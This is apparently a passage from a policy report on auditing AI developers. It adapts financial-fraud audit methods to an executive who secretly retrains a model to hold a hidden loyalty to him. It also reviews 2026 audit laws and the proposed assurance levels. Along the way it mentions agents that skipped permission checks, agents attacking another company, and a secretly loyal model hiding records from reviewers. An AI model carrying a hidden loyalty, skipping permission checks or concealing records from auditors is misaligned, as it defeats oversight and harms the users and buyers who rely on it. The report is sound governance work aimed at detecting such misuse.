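When asked about the March job, the chief executive says he wanted a private assistant that knew his preferences. He says he called the job customer support because he didn't want the staff to gossip. This could be true, since executives have assistants whose job is to put their wishes first.

The auditor compares the executive's explanation with the details of the job, as with the oven company's sale to its distributor. Suppose an executive retrained a whole model, with no approval but his own, and says he wanted a private assistant. An assistant might need only his calendar and a page of written instructions, so the auditor asks why he retrained the model. If he says instead that an outside customer ordered the job, there should be a contract and a payment. His own approval proves little, so it would help to know whether he told the board or the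 safety team, and exactly what he told them.

Where the model went matters most. If it stays in the restricted folder and only he uses it, the explanation is fairly plausible. If the version that customers receive in September was trained from it, the explanation is false and the consequences could be serious. The auditor can check this in the record of which earlier version each training job started with. A file fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, would identify an exact copy but not a version that had been trained further, because any further training changes the code.

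A training run that leaves a gap in the processor-hours but appears in no job record would be harder to examine. The auditor would have no request form or stated purpose, only an electricity reading and perhaps a large file in storage. But the lack of records would itself need explaining, because a developer may keep a sensitive project secret from most of its staff but has little reason to keep it out of its own records.

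### No double entry and no agreed materiality

A false journal entry needs a matching debit or credit. When an executive asks a model for advice on controlling the board, the query usually creates only one record, and deleting it leaves no imbalance elsewhere. A compute job leaves traces in the scheduling software, the electricity meters, the storage system and often the supplier's bills. These can contradict the job record, although they aren't a second entry in the accounting sense. Double entry isn't conclusive either, since WorldCom's books balanced throughout its fraud.

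Computing also has no agreed equivalent of materiality, so it is unclear how large a job must be to matter. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also exceed a threshold for revenue or research spending. It warns that the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

The unexplained 16 million hours would be well above that figure. The March job would be nowhere near it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token. For a model with 480 billion parameters, that gives

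6 × (480 × 10⁹) × (21 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10²² operations,

or about one 165th of the threshold. A developer can alter a model's loyalties for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train the model in the first place.

The best reply is to define materiality by the kind of act rather than its size, much as ISA 240 (Revised) does with fraud by senior managers. A developer could treat as material any undisclosed change to a model that other people will use, and any removal of safeguards at a leader's request. That would cover the March job. Such a rule is harder to write for queries, because a one-page answer might help an executive more than a thousand processor-hours would.

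### Orders that pass through staff and AI agents

The log for the March job contains the chief of staff's name, so an auditor who searched only for jobs under the chief executive's login would not have found it. The chief executive could have given the order orally, leaving no written record. As with a journal entry that the finance chief dictates to a clerk, the auditor has to question the subordinate and select jobs by their features, regardless of who started them. A developer could also require every request to name the person who wanted the job, so that a subordinate concealing an executive's role would at least have to lie in writing.

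AI agents make one part of the audit easier because a leader has to give them orders in a form that a computer can store, so a complete log would contain the instruction itself. But agents can start other agents, and a missing record at any step can break the trail back to that instruction. In the case of the deleted jobs at Anthropic, neither the employee's use nor the agents that skipped permission checks were monitored. Each agent should therefore have an identifier that traces back to a person, and the system should block any agent without one.

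Replacing employees with agents also removes potential witnesses, such as the employees who tried to report HealthSouth's false entries. Davidson notes that if a developer told its staff to keep quiet about a coup, somebody would talk. An executive who can do the work with agents alone doesn't have to tell anyone, so the logs matter more than at a company where people do the work.

### Ambiguous, confidential and privileged queries

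Suppose the chief executive asks a model which officials decide on military purchases of AI, what worries each of them, and how to win them over. He may be planning a sales campaign or something worse, and the query would read the same either way. Checking work against official duties helps when an accountant asks for a tool to break into a power station, but much less with a chief executive, whose duties include talking to governments, raising money and beating competitors.

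An auditor can look at sequences of queries instead of single ones. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because the requests in a cyberattack may look harmless until someone reads them together, according to ai.rud.is. The same would apply to a chief executive who researched certain officials in May, had a model's safeguards removed in June and asked for help with the officials' private accounts in July. But sequences take much longer to read, and a suspicious reader can arrange a busy person's queries into many different stories. The auditor would do better to treat a suspicious sequence as a reason to look for acts, such as a changed model or an unexplained payment, than as proof of a plan.

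Executives also have good reasons to keep some queries private, such as those about mergers, redundancies or their own health. Other queries may contain legally privileged material, meaning confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. In the United States, a company that shows such material to an outsider may lose the right to keep it out of court.

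A reviewer can often decide whether a query needs a closer look without reading its text, by checking the time, the model, the tools it used and the files it opened. An independent lawyer could then read the sensitive queries and pass on only those that are relevant and not privileged. US prosecutors use a similar arrangement, called a filter team, when they seize a law firm's files. The lawyer should also sample the queries that executives mark as legal, because executives could otherwise easily use that label to avoid review.

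Some leaders would respond by taking their questions to a competitor's public model, which would remove those queries from the auditors' population. This gap is less serious because a leader who uses a product anyone can buy gives up the advantage of exclusive access. He would also still need his own company's processors to plant a secret loyalty in its models.

### Harm before the review

A financial auditor usually arrives after the year has ended, when the company can still correct a misstatement. If an executive uses a model to break into a rival's systems, however, a finding nine months later cannot undo the break-in, so a developer also needs controls that can stop such acts. The former OpenAI employee who called for logging describes a stronger measure, in which control systems cover all internal use of frontier models and can intervene in the most urgent cases. But an executive may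 be able to override such a system by switching it off.

An auditor has more time to detect a secret loyalty, because the developer has to train the model, release it and persuade a government or an army to rely on it, which could take months or years. If the auditor reviews large or unusual training jobs every month and traces each model's origins before its release, the findings could come early enough. The March job would have been four weeks old at review instead of six months. Monthly reviews cost more, but leaders who see them often will also learn what the auditor looks for, so the auditor has to keep changing the selection.

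The prospect of a later review may also deter misconduct, as it may in accounting. It would do little to deter an executive who expects to hold absolute power by the time the auditor arrives, but it could deter one who is merely tempted to bias a model in his own favour, because he could lose his career and reputation.

### Which test transfers best

Reviewing the purpose of unusual compute jobs is the test that transfers best, because such jobs are few and most leave behind training data and a model that somebody else can inspect. Reviewers can also ask the main question without double-entry records or sums of money. At Lehman, the question was why the bank paid more for Repo 105 than for an ordinary loan, and here it is why a private assistant required 42,000 processor-hours and a false name.

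Selecting records by suspicious characteristics works for compute jobs but much less well for model queries, because queries are harder to log completely and their meaning is harder to judge.

The retrospective review transfers worst. No rule requires executives to predict what a job or query will achieve, the way accounting rules require them to estimate repair costs, and the results of honest research often differ from forecasts. A developer could require forecasts for large jobs, but an auditor would need several years of them to tell a biased executive from an optimistic one.

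## Who can test senior management and who is told the result

A reviewer who tests a chief executive needs a position the chief executive cannot take away and someone to report findings to who does not work for the chief executive. WorldCom's internal auditors had neither for most of the fraud, because they reported mostly to the finance chief who was running it. US law gives a listed company's outside auditor a stronger position. Anyone reviewing executives' model queries and compute jobs would need another law or a contract to provide a similar position.

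### What gives a financial auditor standing

Most of the auditor's protections are in Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act. Congress added the section in 1995 and expanded it in July 2002, five weeks after WorldCom announced its misstatement. It now requires a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, to choose the auditor, oversee the work and settle disagreements between the auditor and management. The committee's members must be directors who take no consulting fees from the company and have no other affiliation with it. The committee also decides how much to pay the auditor and its own advisers, and the company must provide the money.

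The section also limits what else an audit firm can sell to its client. The firm can't keep the company's books, design its accounting software or run its internal audit, because it would then be checking its own work. The lead partner must hand over to someone else after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. These rules make the auditor less dependent on management, but the company still pays the auditor.

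Auditors cannot force a company to open its records, so Arthur Andersen could not compel WorldCom's controller when he refused it access to the computerized ledger. An auditor's leverage comes from the opinion. If one part of the accounts is wrong or impossible to check, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which approves the rest. If the accounts as a whole are misleading, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who can't get enough evidence to judge the accounts can decline to give an opinion, which is called a disclaimer. Listed companies need an acceptable opinion to meet the SEC's filing rules, and many loan agreements require one too, so refusing access can become very expensive.

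Andersen had this leverage and didn't use it. A reviewer of an AI developer's logs would usually have less, because few developers would lose anything if the reviewer declined to sign.

### What managers have to sign

Before finishing an audit, the auditor obtains signed statements from management, called written representations. Under paragraph 63 of the IAASB's revised fraud standard, managers must acknowledge in these statements that they are responsible for controls against fraud. They must also confirm that they have told the auditor about any fraud or suspected fraud involving management, and about allegations of fraud from employees, former employees, analysts, regulators or others.

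A dishonest manager will probably sign the letter, as WorldCom's did, so it is weak evidence that the accounts are right. It can still be useful, because a dishonest manager who signs has told a specific lie that a prosecutor can quote, rather than just staying silent. An honest subordinate may also refuse to sign.

An AI developer's board could ask for a similar letter. The chief executive would list every model trained or altered on his instructions and every account he knew to be exempt from logging. In the example of the "customer-support tuning" job in March, he would have had to disclose the private assistant or deny in writing that it existed.

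### A suspicion about the chief executive

Suppose the AI developer is listed in the United States and reports a profit of $400 million before tax. Its chief executive has secretly rented 5,000 processors for a year at $2 an hour each, which costs about $88 million. To hide the bill from the computing team, he has the finance department record the rental as an equipment purchase. This treats a running cost as an asset, as WorldCom did with its line costs. Recorded as an expense, the rental would have reduced profit to about $312 million.

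In February 2027 the auditor selects the entry and asks to see the equipment. There isn't any, and an accountant says that the chief executive dictated the entry.

Under paragraph .79 of the PCAOB's AS 2401, the auditor should bring any evidence of possible fraud to an appropriate level of management, however small the sum. If senior management is involved, the auditor should report it directly to the audit committee before issuing the audit report. Paragraph .80 also requires the auditor to evaluate whether missing or faulty controls amount to a material weakness that the committee should hear about. Here, nobody in the finance department could refuse the chief executive's entry.

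Under paragraph 55 of the international standard, the auditor makes inquiries and, if the company has its own investigation process, evaluates whether that process is appropriate. An investigation by a company lawyer who reports to the chief executive would not be appropriate. Under paragraph 56, the partner in charge of the audit then decides whether the team needs to test more and considers what the fraud means for earlier audits. Paragraph 57 requires the auditor to reconsider the reliability of management's representations and of evidence already in the file, so the auditor may have to recheck everything the chief executive explained that year.

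The auditor must also discuss with the directors what work is still needed to complete the audit (paragraph 65). If the accounts remain materially wrong, or the auditor can't get enough evidence to tell, the auditor must work out what that means for the opinion and, if appropriate, take legal advice (paragraph 58). In exceptional circumstances, the auditor can consider withdrawing (paragraph 59).

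So far, only people inside the company have heard about the false entry. Section 10A can take the matter to the SEC, but only if three things are true once the audit committee knows about the illegal act. The act must have a material effect on the accounts. Senior management must have failed to take timely and appropriate action, and the board must have failed to make it do so. And the auditor must reasonably expect this failure to justify a non-standard audit report or a resignation. The auditor then reports these conclusions to the full board "as soon as practicable", and fixed deadlines begin. If the directors received the report on a Monday, they would be:

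| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March 2027 | The company notifies the SEC and gives the auditor a copy of the notice |
| Wednesday 3 March 2027 | If no copy has arrived, the auditor sends the SEC its own report |

The auditor can resign, but it must still send the report by Wednesday. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit over what the auditor writes in it, and the SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to send it.

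The two deadlines are strict, but the steps before them have no time limit. The auditor and the committee might spend weeks arguing about whether the chief executive has done enough to put things right. If the board dismisses him promptly and corrects the accounts, Section 10A does not require anyone to tell the SEC. That seems reasonable for a false entry, but it would be less reassuring if the rented processors had been used to train a model with a secret loyalty, because correcting the accounts would do nothing about the model.

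People outside the company may also learn of a suspicion in other ways. Paragraph .81A of AS 2401 refers to the reports that follow a change of auditor, which may have to mention a disagreement over possible fraud. Under paragraph .82, the old auditor may have to tell the new one about the suspicion when asked, or disclose it in response to a subpoena. Because the international standard applies in many countries, under it the auditor must find out whether local law requires a report to an authority.

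All of this assumes that at least one board member is not a manager. Paragraph 65 makes an exception where everyone charged with governance also manages the company, because the auditor would only be reporting to the managers about their own conduct. Much the same problem arises when a founder can replace the directors at will, even if they are formally independent.

### Why a financial audit would miss most misuse of models

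The audit rules for a developer depend on whether and where its shares trade. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed in the United States, so their auditors follow AS 2401 and Section 10A. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and auditors there use standards based on the international ones. Auditors of privately owned US developers normally follow the AICPA's standards.

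Section 10A covers any company that has filed a registration statement for a public offering and not withdrawn it, even if the statement has not yet taken effect and the shares are not yet trading. For developers that began as private companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, the filing date therefore matters more than the first day of trading.

Even at a listed developer, the financial auditor's interest is in acts that result in a material misstatement of the financial statements (AS 2401, paragraph .05). The secret rental produced such a misstatement because the chief executive disguised the bill. The March job did not, although the model may now put the chief executive ahead of its other users. The job used 42,000 processor-hours at $2 an hour, and the company correctly recorded the $84,000 cost as a research expense.

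Section 10A goes a little further. An auditor who comes across a likely illegal act of any kind must inform management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. This applies even if the act has no material effect on the accounts. If the auditor learned that an executive had used an AI agent to break into a rival's systems, the auditor would have to make sure the committee knew. But the auditor doesn't have to look for break-ins, because the required procedures are aimed at illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the figures. It also may not be illegal for a company to train its own model to favour its chief executive.

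### A separate engagement for usage records

Accountants also check things other than financial statements, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions. They call this an assurance engagement, and the main international standard for it is ISAE 3000 (Revised). One party is responsible for the subject, and a practitioner measures it against stated criteria and writes a report for other people to rely on.

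At the AI developer, the practitioner could examine a statement that the job records for 2027 include every training job on the company's processors, that each record names the person who wanted the job and its purpose, and that nobody has changed a record since the job began. The practitioner could test the first part against processor-hours and electricity readings, the second by examining selected jobs and questioning staff, and the third from the system's log of changes.

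The company and the practitioner also have to agree how much certainty the report will give. They could choose reasonable assurance, as in a financial audit. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and concludes only that nothing has come to light to suggest the statement is wrong. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner reports findings without giving a conclusion. For example, the practitioner might report sending 100 test queries from the chief executive's account and finding 98 in the log, and leave readers to decide what to make of the missing two.

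Reasonable assurance looks achievable for compute jobs, because the practitioner can compare the records with a physical total. Agreed-upon procedures would suit model queries better, at least until developers and practitioners learn from experience what complete query logs look like.

Who signs the contract matters as much as which standard the practitioner follows. A chief executive who hires the practitioner can leave his own office out of the scope or cancel the work the next year. A committee of independent directors should therefore sign the contract and receive the report. A customer could also insist on the engagement. For example, an army about to rely on a developer's models would have good reason to insist, and could refuse to buy them otherwise.

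### The audit laws and commitments of 2026

Several governments and companies have adopted or promised outside reviews of AI developers, but none focuses mainly on executives' own use of models.

| Arrangement | Status | Who receives the findings | Does it reach executives' internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; annual audits from 2028 | The developer, then state officials and the public in redacted form | Partly, if it could contribute to a catastrophe |
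| California SB 813 | Law; developers choose whether to take part | Depends on the contract | Only if the developer asks for it |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register from 2029 | The company that the auditor examined | Only if an audit already covers it |
| EU AI Act | Law | The European Commission, when it investigates | To a limited extent |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on the company | Only if the company includes it |
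| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | Depends on the company | Only if the company gives access |

The Illinois law goes furthest towards a compulsory audit. The state's House of Representatives passed it by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That month, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later for developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

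Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply with it. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

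The framework explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from that use and send the agency a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. But the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what an executive might do. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack closely directed by a chief executive would not meet the last condition, because the executive would be overseeing it. If a secretly loyal model disobeyed the army that had bought it, a lawyer could argue that the model had escaped its user's control,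 but an auditor would have to adopt that reading years before anyone was hurt.

The Act requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased models against unauthorized modification, including by insiders. As is usual with rules about authorization, a chief executive who can authorize any modification can retrain a model without breaking the rule.

The reporting line is weaker than the one for financial audits. The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. It does not require independent directors to choose the auditor or read the report first, and the audit provisions do not provide for the auditor to report directly to the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions, though it must describe and justify them. So the chief executive could hire the auditor, receive the findings about himself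 and decide which parts to redact as trade secrets. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of any covered company's annual revenue.

The Act handles staff complaints better. Developers must give certain safety employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and they share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom an employee accuses of wrongdoing. At HealthSouth, by contrast, Diana Henze's complaint about journal entries ended up with an executive vice-president. Illinois lawmakers could apply the same exception to audit findings. They could also borrow from Section 10A by giving the developer one business day to pass on a serious finding about an executive and requiring the auditor to do so if the developer does not.

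On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two related laws about the people who do the checking. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria and procedures for approving "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. These organizations must report to the state every year on their standards and methods, but not on their findings at each client. Developers may have some incentive to hire one, because a court can take an audit into account in a lawsuit over harm from a model.

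The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct certain AI audits in California, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must be independent, must give their report to the client, and may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. The law could remove some bad auditors, but it doesn't require any developer to be audited.

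Federal rules could eventually replace part of this. A discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act" would have the federal government license organizations to audit the largest developers, according to DLA Piper. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers can comply with federal rules instead of the Illinois law once the state has designated those rules as equivalent or stricter.

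The EU AI Act relies more on a public authority than on private auditors. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can ask for access to the model and its source code. A company cannot withdraw this power by ending a contract. But the developer's duties mainly concern models it places on the EU market, so the Act is less suited to a model that a chief executive has kept to himself.

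Companies have also made promises that no statute requires. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It resembles the arrangement for a listed company's accounts, except that nobody can enforce it in court. Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working within the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Reviewers who are there every day could notice things that an annual visitor would miss, but the chief executive who invites them can also decide which logs they open and later ask them to leave.

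### Four levels of assurance

An audit under any of these arrangements could still give outsiders little confidence if the auditor mostly relied on what the company told it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far an audit's conclusions depend on the company's honesty.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and is recommended as a starting point for the most capable AI systems in general. Auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers. At this level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organization. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 they assume even less, and only at AAL-4, the highest level, can they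 rule out material deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

Only an AAL-4 audit, which nobody can yet perform, would therefore fully cover the chief executive with a secret model. But AAL-4 is stricter than the reasonable assurance of a financial audit, and a developer's auditor could look for deception without being able to rule it out. An AAL-2 audit could use electricity readings, cloud bills and unannounced test queries, which already provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chief executive's word. It would probably catch a careless executive and make it harder for a careful one to hide a model.

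Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and see governance records and records of how a company allocates its computing power. They also want audits to cover internal use, so their proposal suits executives' jobs and queries better than most of the laws do. They suggest sharing unredacted reports with boards, company executives and, in some cases, regulators. That would need to change for reports that concern the chief executive, who should not receive them at the same time as the board.

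Several of the paper's authors work for organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI models and could gain business if audits became compulsory. That is a reason to check their claims about what audits can achieve, although admitting that half the scale is out of reach does little to promote their services.

### Trade secrets

Developers can reasonably object that an auditor who sees training methods and unreleased models might leak them. Financial auditors already handle secrets such as planned mergers. The Illinois law lets a developer require auditors to read material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team.

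These precautions can also help an executive obstruct the audit. If the auditor can't keep a copy of the job records, the chief executive could have someone change them after the auditor leaves. To detect this, the auditor could take away a file fingerprint, which is too short to contain trade secrets but would no longer match the records if anyone edited them. The board committee or an independent security officer should set any such restrictions, since the chief executive is the person under review.

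### Auditors paid by the company

Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another six years. The auditor risks losing $30 million by accusing the chief executive. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't remove this risk, because the developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire another auditor next year.

A fixed term that only the board committee could end would reduce the risk. The state could also collect the money and pay the auditor itself. Illinois will already charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act, and it could extend that charge to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. But public payment doesn't guarantee independence, because the state can also favour obliging auditors.

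Auditors can depend on a developer for access to models as well as for fees. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave METR the roughly $400,000 of model credits used in the investigation, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong, but using a company's own model to read the logs in a review of its chief executive would be risky, because a model with a secret loyalty to him might leave out the records that mattered. The auditor should use a different developer's model, or have people read a random sample of the records the company's model cleared.

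### Scarce expertise

Few people understand both audit evidence and the training of large models, and many of those who know the most about training work for the companies under review. An audit team could combine an accountant, who would know how to check that a list of jobs is complete, with an engineer, who could see that 16 billion tokens of conversations about pleasing the chief executive don't belong in customer support. The Illinois law lets an auditor employ technical experts or hire them under contract.

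Recruiting engineers from developers also creates conflicts of interest. Someone who hopes to return to the company next year may not want to upset its chief executive. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for moves in either direction between developers and auditors. These reduce the conflict but shrink an already small pool of candidates, and auditors need enough qualified people to do the work well. Even in financial auditing, an established profession with detailed standards, inspectors often find poor work on journal entries.

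### Reviewers who gain power

A reviewer who can read a chief executive's confidential queries could sell the information, trade on it or use it to pressure the executive. Governments could misuse it too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state as well as company leaders, and an official with access to every AI executive's queries would have leverage over the whole industry.

The reviewers should therefore have narrow powers. They can read records and ask questions, but they do not need to run unreleased models, change logs or give orders to staff. The company can require two reviewers from different organizations to approve before a sensitive query is opened, and it can record every search the reviewers make. The independent lawyer who filters privileged queries would also limit what they see. An executive who considered a search improper could complain to the board committee,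 which would have the record of that search.

Somebody also has to check the reviewers. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The SEC's recent shake-up of the PCAOB shows how vulnerable such a body can be. If one regulator received all the findings, a government could protect a friendly executive by replacing the regulator's leaders. A finding would be harder to suppress if it also went to the company's independent directors and a second authority, such as a state attorney general.
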